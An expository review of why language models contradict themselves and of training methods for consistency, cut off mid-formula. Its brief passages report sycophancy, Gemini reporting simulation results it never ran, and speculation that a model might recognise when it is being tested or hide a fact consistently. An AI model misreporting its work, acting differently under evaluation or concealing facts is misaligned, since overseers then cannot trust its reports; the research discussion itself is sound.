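In 2021, an early language model called XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw, which cannot all be true. Betz and Richardson (2022) give this as an example of the contradictions they set out to explain in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*. The causes of such contradictions include the training text, how developers score a model's answers, random sampling, and the wording of the question. The cause affects what we can infer about the model's beliefs. If two answers conflict only because of random sampling, the model may be undecided, which is not irrational.

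### Disagreement in the text and random sampling

Suppose 60% of the training texts that mention a certain painter's birthplace give it as Ghent and 40% as Bruges. A model predicts these texts best if it gives "Ghent" a probability of 0.6 and "Bruges" 0.4. If later training doesn't change these probabilities and a researcher asks where the painter was born in two separate conversations at temperature 1, the answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. At temperature 0, the model will output "Ghent" every time.

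The usual training objectives do nothing to discourage such conflicts. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers train a model to maximise a sum of the form

Σ log p(y | x),

where x is a prompt and y is the desired response. Each term concerns a single prompt. A model that answers "Ghent" to one question and "Bruges" to a rewording of it pays for whatever errors it makes on each, but nothing extra for the conflict. Reinforcement learning has the same form, with a reward for each response in place of the log probability. Pres and colleagues propose scoring related answers together instead.

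### Training as a vote

Disagreement among authors can lead a model to contradict itself even at temperature 0. Suppose three medical sources discuss whether a drug lowers blood pressure (p), whether it prevents strokes if it lowers blood pressure (if p then q), and whether it prevents strokes (q).

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source B | Yes | No | No |
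| Source C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each source is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It requires at least three statements that cannot all be true together, because a majority cannot accept both a claim and its negation.

A model that matches these frequencies gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 for p, 2/3 for the conditional and 1/3 for q. At temperature 0, it gives the more probable answer to each question and contradicts itself every time. At temperature 1, with the three questions in separate conversations, it contradicts itself about 48% of the time (13/27). Lowering the temperature removes the conflict about the painter but makes this one more frequent.

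The probabilities are coherent. Since p, the conditional and not-q cannot all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. The model gives each a 1/3 probability of being false, so they add up to exactly 1. In general, if every source has a consistent opinion on every question, the average of their opinions obeys the laws of probability. The contradiction appears only when someone turns the probabilities into yes-or-no answers, as in the preface paradox.

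Betz and Richardson tested whether trained networks behave like such a vote. They simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some or all of 200 items, which we can think of as tennis players ordered by height. Each group produced 101,000 short texts in an artificial language, and each author wrote only comparisons they believed. Betz and Richardson trained a small transformer on each group's texts, then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and treated the probability of each word as the model's credence.

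When more than two-thirds of the authors had a view they could express, the model's credence typically differed by 0.10 to 0.15 from the share of authors who agreed. When no author had such a view, the typical difference was 0.34 to 0.44. A network computes a probability for every question, including those that no text has addressed. Betz and Richardson counted a missing view as 0.5, so the models were far from neutral on these questions. Some of these credences may be sound inferences. In half of the groups, the authors compared only players close together in their rankings, and a model could work out the remaining comparisons from chains of these.

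Some models violated as many as one in five of the constraints on sets of three comparisons. A model's violation rate had a correlation of 0.54 with the rate in its group's votes. Betz and Richardson conclude, "for lack of an alternative explanation", that voting caused the incoherence, but that correlation leaves about 70% of the variance unexplained. Their test also counts some coherent credences as violations. It requires the two lowest credences in any three statements that cannot all be true to add up to at most 1, but in the drug example they add up to 4/3. The violations therefore show where yes-or-no answers are liable to conflict, but not necessarily where credences break the laws of probability.

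The comparison with a vote is weaker for models trained on ordinary text. Some texts circulate in thousands of copies, so their authors get more than one vote. A prompt also gives clues about which kind of text comes next. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* describes a common theory that training data is a mixture of sources and that the best predictor infers from the prompt which source it is continuing. After a prompt that reads like a medical journal, such a model would follow medical journals rather than every author on the internet. We would then expect its answers to agree more often within one conversation than between conversations. Betz and Richardson leave open how much of the inconsistency in large models comes from this kind of voting.

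### Wording, the user's opinion and one-way facts

A model's answers can depend on the order of the questions as well as their wording. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares people with GPT-4o and a Claude model in a scenario about doctors and nurses. Like people, the models gave probabilities close to those that Bayes' theorem produces from their own estimates. But the models' final answers changed considerably when the researchers asked for the estimates in a different order.

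Models also tend to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. Pres and colleagues treat it as a failure of invariance. If two prompts ask the same thing and differ only in the opinion the user expresses, the answers should be the same. Each answer may look reasonable alone, so a researcher has to compare the two to see the failure.

This requirement is too strict when the user's opinion is evidence. If a nurse says that her patient is getting worse, a sensible adviser takes that into account. *BASIL* (2025) allows for this by assessing sycophancy in Bayesian terms. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in some claim and the user, who is right about such claims 70% of the time, says it is true. The model's credence should rise to 0.7. If it rises to 0.95, the excess is sycophancy. Tests for contradictions between conversations should therefore keep the users' opinions the same or leave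 them out.

A model can also learn a fact in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on "The architect of the town hall is Ida Brandt" might name Brandt when asked who designed the town hall, but not name the town hall when asked what Brandt designed. Training on that sentence raises the probability of "Ida Brandt" after "town hall", but the objective does not require it to raise the probability of "town hall" after "Ida Brandt". The model contradicts itself only if it guesses, for instance that Brandt designed only a library, instead of replying that it does not know.

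### Three conditions for agreement

Pres and colleagues accept that a model might become consistent without being trained for consistency directly. They say this can happen only if the process that generates the data has certain regularities, the model is expressive enough to capture them, and the training data covers enough cases.

Regularity matters because a few facts can determine the truth of many statements. Two hundred tennis players form 19,900 pairs, but a single ranking by height settles every comparison. A model that learned the ranking could not contradict itself about any of them, while one that stored each comparison separately could. Theoretical work also suggests that regularity matters. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes a 2022 result showing that an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple statistical sources performs Bayesian inference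 on its prompt, provided that the sources are regular and distinguishable. The result does not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

Betz and Richardson designed their data to lack this regularity. Each author had a ranking, but the authors disagreed and there was no correct ranking behind the texts. Models were less consistent when the authors disagreed more. The experiment therefore supports the condition, but it does not measure how consistent a model would become if all its texts described one real order. Betz and Richardson's follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, again found that models trained only on consistent texts were inconsistent overall before any further training.

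The three capitals do have a real order, so the conflict between the model's answers about them must have another cause. Few people have reason to write down whether Paris is north of Warsaw, and a model that has not placed the cities on a common scale must answer from whatever it associates with each pair. The cause is poor coverage in the training data, limited model capacity, or both. For facts with no pattern, such as the birthdays of minor officials, the training data has to include each fact. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that a model has to memorise each such fact separately, because none can be worked out from the others.

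Gaps in what training text covers may also explain some cases where models weigh evidence poorly. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) suggests that training text contains mostly well-justified claims and correct explanations, so models rarely see how people handle coincidences or conflicting beliefs. This is speculative, but it is compatible with disagreement among writers. Two articles may contradict each other without either mentioning the other's evidence, and a model trained on both would see the disagreement but not how anyone resolved it.

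Pres and colleagues doubt that more data will solve the problem, because developers have nearly run out of easily available text and models are still sycophantic and inconsistent about facts. These failures show that at least one condition does not hold, but not which one. To examine capacity separately, we need models of different sizes, ideally trained on the same text.

### Do larger models revise their credences more consistently?

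Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared models of different sizes from five families. None had been fine-tuned into chatbots. In one item, a speaker's favourite author might be Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers social observers. Imran and colleagues used the models' token probabilities to find how likely each author was before the evidence, how likely each was after it, and how likely the evidence was given each author. They took each of these from a separate instance, so this is a test of consistency between conversations. For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they calculated

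expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

According to Bayes' theorem, a model's observed updates should equal the expected updates. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two, calculated for each model over 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and preceding conversation. The table also gives the gradient (the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones), which would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

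| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also rose with scores on four of six common benchmarks. Larger models are often trained on more text, so this correlation does not separate capacity from coverage. The Pythia models offer a cleaner comparison because their developers trained every size on the same text, and the coefficient still rose with size. More training steps improved it only slightly in these models, and the improvement was not statistically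 significant. The Pythia results are good evidence for the capacity condition, at least among small models.

The title of a later paper, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite conclusion. Chen and colleagues compared several ways in which a model can take in evidence. Some led to nearly Bayesian updates, while in others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learned. They measured how far an update deviates from Bayes' theorem, which they call the information processing gap. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), Chen and colleagues computed the correct update from the model's own prior probabilities and likelihoods, over four fixed hypotheses.

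Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the measures. Suppose a model starts with even odds between two hypotheses and finds the evidence four times as likely on one as on the other. By Bayes' theorem, its credence in the favoured hypothesis should rise to 0.80. If it shifts its odds only to two to one, its credence rises to 0.67. A model that always moved half as far as it should on the logarithmic scale would have a coefficient of 1, because correlation ignores the slope, but nearly every update would show a gap from the correct one. Imran and colleagues' models also moved too little, so they were increasingly Bayesian by the coefficient but still far from Bayesian by the gaps. Even the largest had a slope below one half. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suspect that it has to do with how improbable the phrases used as evidence were.

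The choice of measure may also explain an earlier negative result. Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and attributed this to the reversal curse. Their explanation is plausible because the test compares the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Imran and colleagues reply that the curse should have worsened their own results too. They suspect that Fluri and colleagues' measure, based on the size of errors, gave GPT-4 a lower score for making more confident predictions. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) similarly contrasts good average performance with failures to obey Bayesian rules in particular cases.

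The two studies also varied different things. Imran and colleagues changed the model and kept the procedure fixed, while Chen and colleagues found large differences between procedures. A bigger model with a poor procedure could therefore be less Bayesian than a smaller one with a good procedure. Asking for Bayesian updates is not enough. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' credences correlated moderately with the correct ones, but the deviations persisted when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' theorem.

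Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found severe errors in Llama-3.1-70B, which is several times larger than any model in Imran and colleagues' study. Across 1,084 estimates of an opponent's poker hand, the model stayed closer to the odds from the cards alone than to the odds that also took the opponent's play into account. This is compatible with the trend with model size because Ilanyan and Jain compared the model's estimates with the correct answer for the game, whereas Imran and colleagues compared each model with its own probabilities. A model that badly misjudged what a large bet means could update consistently and still be wrong about the hand.

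### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning before answering could make a model more consistent, because the model can work out an answer instead of relying on an association with the question's wording. But reasoning could make the model less consistent, since each line of reasoning is randomly sampled and can lead to a different answer, as Smolin and Wilder found.

Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which does not reason before answering, on forecasts of future events. They used ten sets of related questions for each of three rules of probability. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95% with reviewers than at least 90%. When they asked a set's questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation,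 violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. These rates seem to count small discrepancies along with large ones, because any difference between two prices for the same bet allows a sure loss.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. The results could also arise because a model follows different sources after different prompts. Agreement within one conversation is weaker evidence of belief than agreement between conversations, because a model that can see its earlier numbers can choose new ones to match. Gemini and Gemma could reason clearly but were still inconsistent between conversations, although the comparison does not show whether they would have been less consistent without that ability.

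A second experiment by Filbry and colleagues tests reasoning more directly. In a game of twenty questions, a model estimates, for each of several animals, how likely the answer to a question such as "Does it swim?" is to be "yes". From these judgements, the researchers calculated the credences the model should have after a series of answers and compared them with those it gave. Turning on reasoning brought the two much closer for all three models tested, and Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Reasoning alone was not always enough in a harder task that needed numerical simulation, where Gemini sometimes reported the results of simulations it had not run. Gemini did well once it could use a program to run them.

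Other results are less clear. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) measured how much models' credences about heart disease varied with the framing of the task. A version labelled "GPT-Min" scored 0.145 and one labelled "GPT-High" scored 0.075. If the labels refer to reasoning effort, as seems likely, more reasoning made the credences steadier. But a Llama model scored 0.072, and the two GPT versions hardly differed on a second measure, averaged over several data sets. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that reasoning raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points and lowered it in several categories. Models' consistency was on average 10.3 points below their accuracy, so some of their correct answers were partly luck. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best ratio of consistency (74.0%) to accuracy (80.3%). In Luo and colleagues' guessing game, reasoning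 made some models' secret choices drift more.

Reasoning therefore seems to help most when a model can combine the relevant judgements in one calculation. There is less evidence that it makes answers agree across separate conversations.

### Tracking one world or repeating one source

A model's answers may agree because they depend on one representation of how things are, or because the model is repeating one text. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in his first Sherlock Holmes novel and in the leg in the second. A model that repeated the novels would repeat the contradiction, while one that kept track of a single Watson would have to settle on one wound or explain the difference. But most texts are more consistent than these novels, and a model could recite a good encyclopedia article without contradicting itself.

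In an earlier experiment that Betz and Richardson cite, Kassner and colleagues trained a model on an artificial set of logically related facts. They found that what the model accepted depended mainly on memorisation and on how often each fact appeared, and much less on reasoning from the other facts.

To tell the two sources of agreement apart, a researcher can ask about neighbouring facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* distinguishes structured beliefs, which connect with related facts, from isolated ones. If a model answers the main question correctly, the odds that its belief is structured are

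prior odds × P(neighbours correct | structured) / P(neighbours correct | isolated).

Suppose the model would get each of five neighbouring questions right with probability 0.9 if its belief were structured and 0.4 if it were isolated. If the answers are independent, five correct answers multiply the odds that the belief is structured by (0.9 / 0.4)⁵, or about 58. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, and the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. If one memorised article answers all five, the model might get each right with probability 0.9 either way, and the odds would stay the same. The questions should therefore draw on different texts or have answers that no text states, such as which of two obscure villages lies further north.

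Another test is to change a fact and see which other answers change. Pres and colleagues want a model's factual answers to depend on a single "world state", so that when the model learns something new, every answer that depends on it changes too. Suppose a user tells a model that a museum has moved from Lyon to Lille. If the model keeps track of where the museum is, it should now recommend a different railway station and hotel. A model that is repeating memorized text may name the new city but still send visitors to the old station.

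A model that passes both tests may still describe the world inaccurately. Chen and colleagues found that learned rules of thumb often did better on a task than exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own probabilities, and concluded that those probabilities were inaccurate. In such cases, following Bayes' theorem exactly would have made the model more consistent but worse at the task.

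## Methods for making statements consistent

Ordinary training does not penalise a model for giving two answers that conflict, so researchers have looked for other ways to remove conflicts. Early systems left the model unchanged and corrected its answers afterwards with a solver. Later methods train the model to give consistent answers by itself. Most of them improve consistency on the relations they target, and several improve accuracy too. But consistency sometimes gets worse on relations the training leaves out, and a model can also become consistent by saying less or by repeating the same mistake.

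### Repairing answers outside the model

BeliefBank, a system from 2021, stored a model's yes-or-no answers and checked them against hand-written rules, such as "every bird is an animal". It settled conflicts with a weighted MaxSAT solver, which takes a set of formulas that each have a weight. When the formulas cannot all be true, the solver looks for the truth values that minimize the total weight of the false ones.

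Suppose a model labels three statements as true: bats fly (with confidence 0.9), if bats fly then they are birds (0.8), and bats are not birds (0.6). The three cannot all be true. Giving up any one of them would resolve the contradiction, and the solver, which uses the confidences as weights, gives up the last because it has the lowest weight. The system now counts bats as birds. Its statements are consistent, but it has given up a true statement and kept a false rule.

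Adding related statements can prevent this. Suppose the model also accepts that bats are mammals, with weight 0.7, and that no mammal is a bird, with weight 0.9. Calling bats birds then creates a second conflict, which raises the total weight given up to at least 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Giving up the false rule is now the repair with the smallest total, 0.8.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord et al., 2023) introduces REFLEX, a system that collects related statements automatically. For a multiple-choice question, REFLEX turns each option into a statement and prompts the model for reasons that would imply it. It then prompts the model to label each reason true or false, and to do the same for the claim that the reasons imply the statement. It repeats these steps for the reasons. It also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two is true. The resulting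 graph had more than 350 nodes and 80 constraints per question. A MaxSAT solver then finds the set of label changes with the lowest total penalty, and REFLEX discards any rules that still conflict with the result.

In one example, the model answered "yes" both when asked whether giraffes give live birth and when asked whether spiders do, and it was more confident in its answer about spiders. The solver still flipped that answer because the graph contained enough evidence against it.

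Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of questions, using a model with 11 billion parameters that is now very old. They took the rules whose premises the system accepted and measured consistency as the share of those rules whose conclusions it also accepted.

| Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
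| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, as expected, since the solver minimises conflicts in the same graph used to score consistency. Accuracy barely changed, so the repairs must have introduced about as many wrong answers as they removed. One question was which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model correctly labelled river deltas a wrong answer, but it gave high confidence to two false claims, that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver flipped the correct answer to fit these claims. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and found that false beliefs like these contributed to about 30% of the errors. In about another 30%, the graph lacked a rule needed to support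 the right answer.

REFLEX does not change the model, so the model can make the same mistake again when it answers without the solver. REFLEX also builds a separate graph for each question, so the repaired answers to two questions can contradict each other. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph for many questions, or using the repaired answers to update the model.

### An objective that scores answers together

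Many methods that do change the model fit a formula that Pres and colleagues propose. Developers choose the model's parameters θ to maximise

L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)],

where L is the usual score for single answers, x₁ to xₙ are related prompts, and y₁ to yₙ are the model's answers to them. The function φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they do not, and E averages it over sampled answers. The number λ controls how much consistency counts.

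The two terms interact in the example of the painter, where 60% of texts give the birthplace as Ghent and 40% give it as Bruges. Let L be the average log probability that the model gives to the towns in those texts, and let φ compare the model's answers to two wordings of the question. With λ = 3, three possible models score as follows.

| Probability of "Ghent" | L | Chance of conflict | Total |
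|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −2.11 |
| 0.9 | −0.98 | 0.18 | −1.52 |
| 0.1 | −1.42 | 0.18 | −1.96 |

The model that matches the texts has the best L but the worst total. The model that nearly always answers "Ghent" has the best total, but one that nearly always answers "Bruges" also has a better total than the model that matches the texts, because the consistency term rewards agreement on either town equally. Only L favours Ghent, because more texts name it, and those texts may be wrong.

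Pres and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which considers only parameters that satisfy the constraint, and another that moves the model towards the nearest distribution of answers that satisfies it. All versions require someone to specify which answers fit together, which is harder than it looks. For example, Pres and colleagues' rule for factual consistency requires a model to give contradictory verdicts on any two statements that contradict each other. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" contradicts "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", but both are false, so the rule, taken literally, would penalise a model for judging both correctly.

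Pres and colleagues anticipate a general version of this objection, that their proposal only moves the difficulty from specifying good answers to specifying good relations between answers. They reply that a language model can act as the judge, because recognising whether two answers are consistent is much easier than writing consistent answers. This is plausible for answers to two wordings of one question. Judging longer arguments involves the same problems of translation and unstated assumptions as any other consistency test.

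### A loss for logical rules

Rules already in logical form don't require a judge. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) train models, which they call LoCo-LMs, directly on such rules. They ask a model questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and treat the probability of an affirmative answer as the probability that the model takes the claim to be true. They then use these probabilities to calculate the probability that a rule holds, assuming that the model's answers are independent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the rule's probability.

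The rule "if p then q" fails only when p is true and q is false, so its probability is

1 − P(p) × (1 − P(q)).

With P(p) = 0.9 and P(q) = 0.4, the probability of the rule "if p then q" is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. A developer would probably want the model to infer q from p, which would raise P(q). But lowering P(p) from 0.9 to 0.1 while P(q) stays at 0.4 also raises the rule's probability, to 0.94, and reduces the loss from 0.78 to 0.06. If p is true, this change makes the model less accurate even though its outputs are more consistent.

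When a database records whether p is true, Calanzone and colleagues' remedy is to add that fact to the rule. If p is true, the formula becomes "p, and if p then q". This is satisfied only when p and q are both true, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Lowering P(p) to 0.1 would reduce that probability to 0.04, so the model has to raise P(q) instead. The remedy depends on the database because consistency alone doesn't establish whether p is true. They also warn that someone could use the same method with false rules to steer a model to conclusions of their choice.

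Because the loss assumes that the model's answers are independent, it rewards certainty as well as coherence. Suppose the model gives a claim and its negation a credence of 0.5 each. These credences are coherent, but if the two answers were independent, exactly one of them would be "yes" only half the time, so the loss treats the model as inconsistent. With credences of 0.99 and 0.01, the probability of exactly one "yes" rises to about 0.98. The loss can therefore push a model that is properly undecided towards certainty. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can bias what a model learns, citing earlier work on this kind of loss.

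The first experiment used a small question-answering model trained on facts about 7 things, such as the albatross, and tested on facts about 85 things. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when the model misses truths or makes false claims. Consistency is the share of if-then rules that the model follows, counting only the rules whose "if" part it accepts.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
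|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Solver applied to the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training on the facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Logical loss | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Ordinary training failed because about 90% of the facts in the database are negative, and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. When Calanzone and colleagues used 75% of a larger set of facts, including many of the conclusions, ordinary training matched the logical loss in consistency and slightly exceeded it in accuracy. The advantage of the logical loss is therefore that it needs fewer facts. The gains extended to things absent from training, although Calanzone and colleagues suspect this was because the new facts closely resembled the old ones.

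### Giving the model a diagram of the logic

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe LoGIST in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*. The method targets a different kind of consistency, in which a model reaches the same verdict when the premises change in form but not in meaning. They took reasoning problems built from if-then rules and rewrote the rules using standard logical equivalences, such as changing "if p then q" to "not p, or q" or adding double negations. After a mixture of such changes, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their verdicts on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more than when they were asked the original problems again. Adding the equivalences to the prompt helped little or not at all.

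Some of the rewritten sentences are hard for people too. One has the form "It is not the case that A or B, or C", where A, B and C are claims about one woman's interest in films. Liu and colleagues argue that difficulty was not the main reason answers changed, because they changed from wrong to right nearly as often as from right to wrong. But the example is also ambiguous, since "it is not the case" could apply to everything after it. A model that read it that way would reach a different verdict without making a logical error.

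LoGIST converts the formal version of each problem into a decision diagram. The diagram for "if p then q" starts by checking whether p is true. If p is false, the rule holds, and otherwise the result depends on q. "Not p, or q" produces the same diagram, because a diagram depends only on which combinations of truth values make a formula true and on a fixed order of checks. A small neural network turns the diagram into a list of numbers, which the language model uses through extra attention layers as it reasons.

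Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on problems with if-then rules and tested it on four kinds of rewriting that were not in its training data. They used three training methods: supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning that reward a correct final answer. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed, averaged over the four kinds of rewriting, and the percentage accuracy on problems with mixed rewriting.

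| Training | Changed verdicts | With LoGIST | Accuracy | With LoGIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 20.3 | 15.8 | 63.5 | 65.1 |
| PPO | 31.0 | 15.3 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | 35.6 | 19.8 | 62.7 | 66.8 |

LoGIST used reinforcement learning to cut inconsistency from above 30% to between 15% and 20%. Accuracy rose by only a few points, so much of the new agreement must be on wrong verdicts. Accuracy on the FOLIO problems also rose, by three to four points.

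This is good evidence of transfer to new forms of the same rules. But the trained model still relies on a program to supply the diagram for every new problem, and it is the program that identifies when two forms are equivalent. The way the model receives the diagram matters too. When Liu and colleagues gave it as text in the prompt instead, inconsistency on the mixed problems rose slightly under supervised training. The diagram need not be perfect. In another test, an untrained copy of the model translated the problems into logic and got the structure right 73.6% of the time, and accuracy on the mixed problems with GRPO was still 65.6%.

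### Producing answers and judging them

A model may write an answer and then reject it when asked whether it is correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to remove this conflict in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. They call a model a generator when it produces answers and a validator when it judges them. They chose tasks on which models are better validators than generators, so that the judgements could improve the answers.

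The two sets of probabilities should not simply be equal. If someone asks for a noble gas, helium and oganesson are both correct, and a good validator accepts both. A generator will nearly always give helium, because people mention it far more often. Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this by also asking the model for an incorrect answer. They score an answer y to a question x by

log P(y | asked for a correct answer to x) − log P(y | asked for an incorrect answer to x).

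Suppose the probabilities are these.

| Answer | Asked for a noble gas | Asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 |
| Hydrogen | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Oganesson | 0.0003 | 0.00002 | 15 |

Hydrogen is not a noble gas, but its raw probability is 100 times that of oganesson, which is one. After the correction, oganesson ranks as high as helium and well above hydrogen. A correction that takes less compute subtracts the log probability of the answer without any question. Training then takes pairs of answers to the same question and raises the corrected score of the one the validator rates higher. Training also uses some labeled answers to keep both the generator and the validator accurate.

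The largest gain came on Python exercises with Gemma 4 31B, where the correlation between the generator's and the validator's scores rose from 0.22 to 0.76, and the chance that a correct program scored higher than an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%. Fine-tuning on labelled answers alone reached 0.29 and 85%, so alignment with the validator contributed much of the gain. But for Qwen 3.5 9B on the same exercises, fine-tuning on labels ranked programs better than alignment did (94% against 89%). The choice of correction can also affect results greatly. When Gemma 2 9B had to follow detailed instructions, the ranking score was 78% before training, 85% with the correction that needs less compute and 61% with the other.

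The validators, which were more accurate to begin with, stayed as accurate or improved, so the agreement did not come from making them worse. The test questions were new but came from tasks the models had trained on, and Rodriguez and colleagues did not test whether the alignment helps with other relations, such as implication. The method improves the ranking of many possible answers, most of which a user would never see, but they did not show that a model's most likely answer became more accurate.

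### Training on the model's own conclusions

To remedy the inconsistency they found in their study of simulated authors, Betz and Richardson trained the model on texts it had generated itself. The idea comes from reflective equilibrium, a philosophers' term for the state someone reaches by adjusting her judgements and principles until they fit together. If a model is confident that Anna is taller than Ben and that Ben is taller than Carl, it can write that Anna is taller than Carl. Training on this sentence then lowers its credence that Carl is taller than Anna.

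The procedure reduced logical incoherence and corrected the models' general over- or underconfidence. In the follow-up study, similar training also helped models update their other credences in response to a new piece of evidence. But these experiments tested only one relation, the order of items in a ranking, so they cannot show whether the gains would extend to others. The texts in the first study also had no true ranking behind them, so accuracy could not be measured, and a model could settle on an order that none of the texts' authors held.

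Deductive closure training, which Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to ordinary language. Given a set of documents, the model writes statements that follow from them or contradict them, estimates which statements are true, and finds the most probable consistent set of truth values. Developers then fine-tune the model on the statements labeled true. If a document reports that a museum has moved from Lyon to Lille, the model might write that the museum is in northern France and that visitors to Lyon can no longer see it. After training, it should give these answers without deriving them. In effect, the method makes a repair like REFLEX's once and stores the result in the weights.

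If the documents come from a trusted source, the method adds new facts to the model together with their consequences. Akyürek and colleagues reported that this raised accuracy by 3% to 26% on tests that included the reversal curse. When the model wrote the starting documents itself, its accuracy in checking facts rose by 12% on one test. These gains compare well with REFLEX, which left accuracy flat. But the method trains directly only on consequences that the model writes down, so it spreads a new fact to related questions rather than making the model more consistent in general.

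### Empty answers and rigid ones

A model can satisfy many rules trivially. For example, a model that answers "no" to every question never violates "if p then q", because it never accepts p. With P(p) = P(q) = 0.01, the rule has a probability of 0.99 under the logical loss. Calanzone and colleagues' consistency score doesn't reward this, because it counts only rules whose first part the model accepts. Requiring exactly one of a claim and its negation to be true also excludes constant answers, since giving both the same answer violates the rule.

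Vague answers are harder to exclude because they can avoid contradiction. A model that dates a treaty to 1648 in one conversation and 1659 in another could become consistent by always answering "in the seventeenth century." Pres and colleagues warn that consistency training may produce overly cautious models that answer like this. They recommend combining it with training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Either helps only if it is strong enough to keep the model's answers definite.

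Training can also make a model ignore differences that matter. A model should answer "Can I take ibuprofen?" differently if the user adds that she has a stomach ulcer. If a judge wrongly treats the two prompts as equivalent, training for the same answer teaches the model to disregard the ulcer. Pres and colleagues accept that a model should answer some requests differently for different users, for instance when the users' values differ. They consider it an open question when consistency becomes harmful rigidity.

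Pres and colleagues also raise a more speculative worry. If a model is under pressure to behave consistently in many settings and to match its own descriptions of its behaviour, representing what it is and what it tends to do may be an efficient way to do both. That representation could help it recognise when developers are testing or training it. Pres and colleagues add that consistent behaviour does not guarantee honesty. A model that conceals the same fact in every conversation would pass any test for contradictions between conversations.

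### When the answer to copy is a bad one

Several methods try to make a model less sycophantic by training it for consistency. Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues devised, starts with a neutral prompt and records the model's answer. It then adds a cue that should not matter, such as the user's opinion, and fine-tunes the model to give the recorded answer anyway. In the notation of *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), the loss is

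−Σ log π(y | x),

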